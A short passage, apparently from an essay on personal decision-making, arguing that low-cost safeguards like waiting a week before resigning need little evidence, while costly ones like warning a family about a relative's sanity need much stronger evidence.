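A safeguard that ranks low in the table may still be worth using. Waiting a week before resigning from a job does almost no harm, so weak evidence is enough to justify it. Warning a family about a relative's sanity could do real damage if the warning is wrong, so it would need much stronger evidence than anyone has so far.
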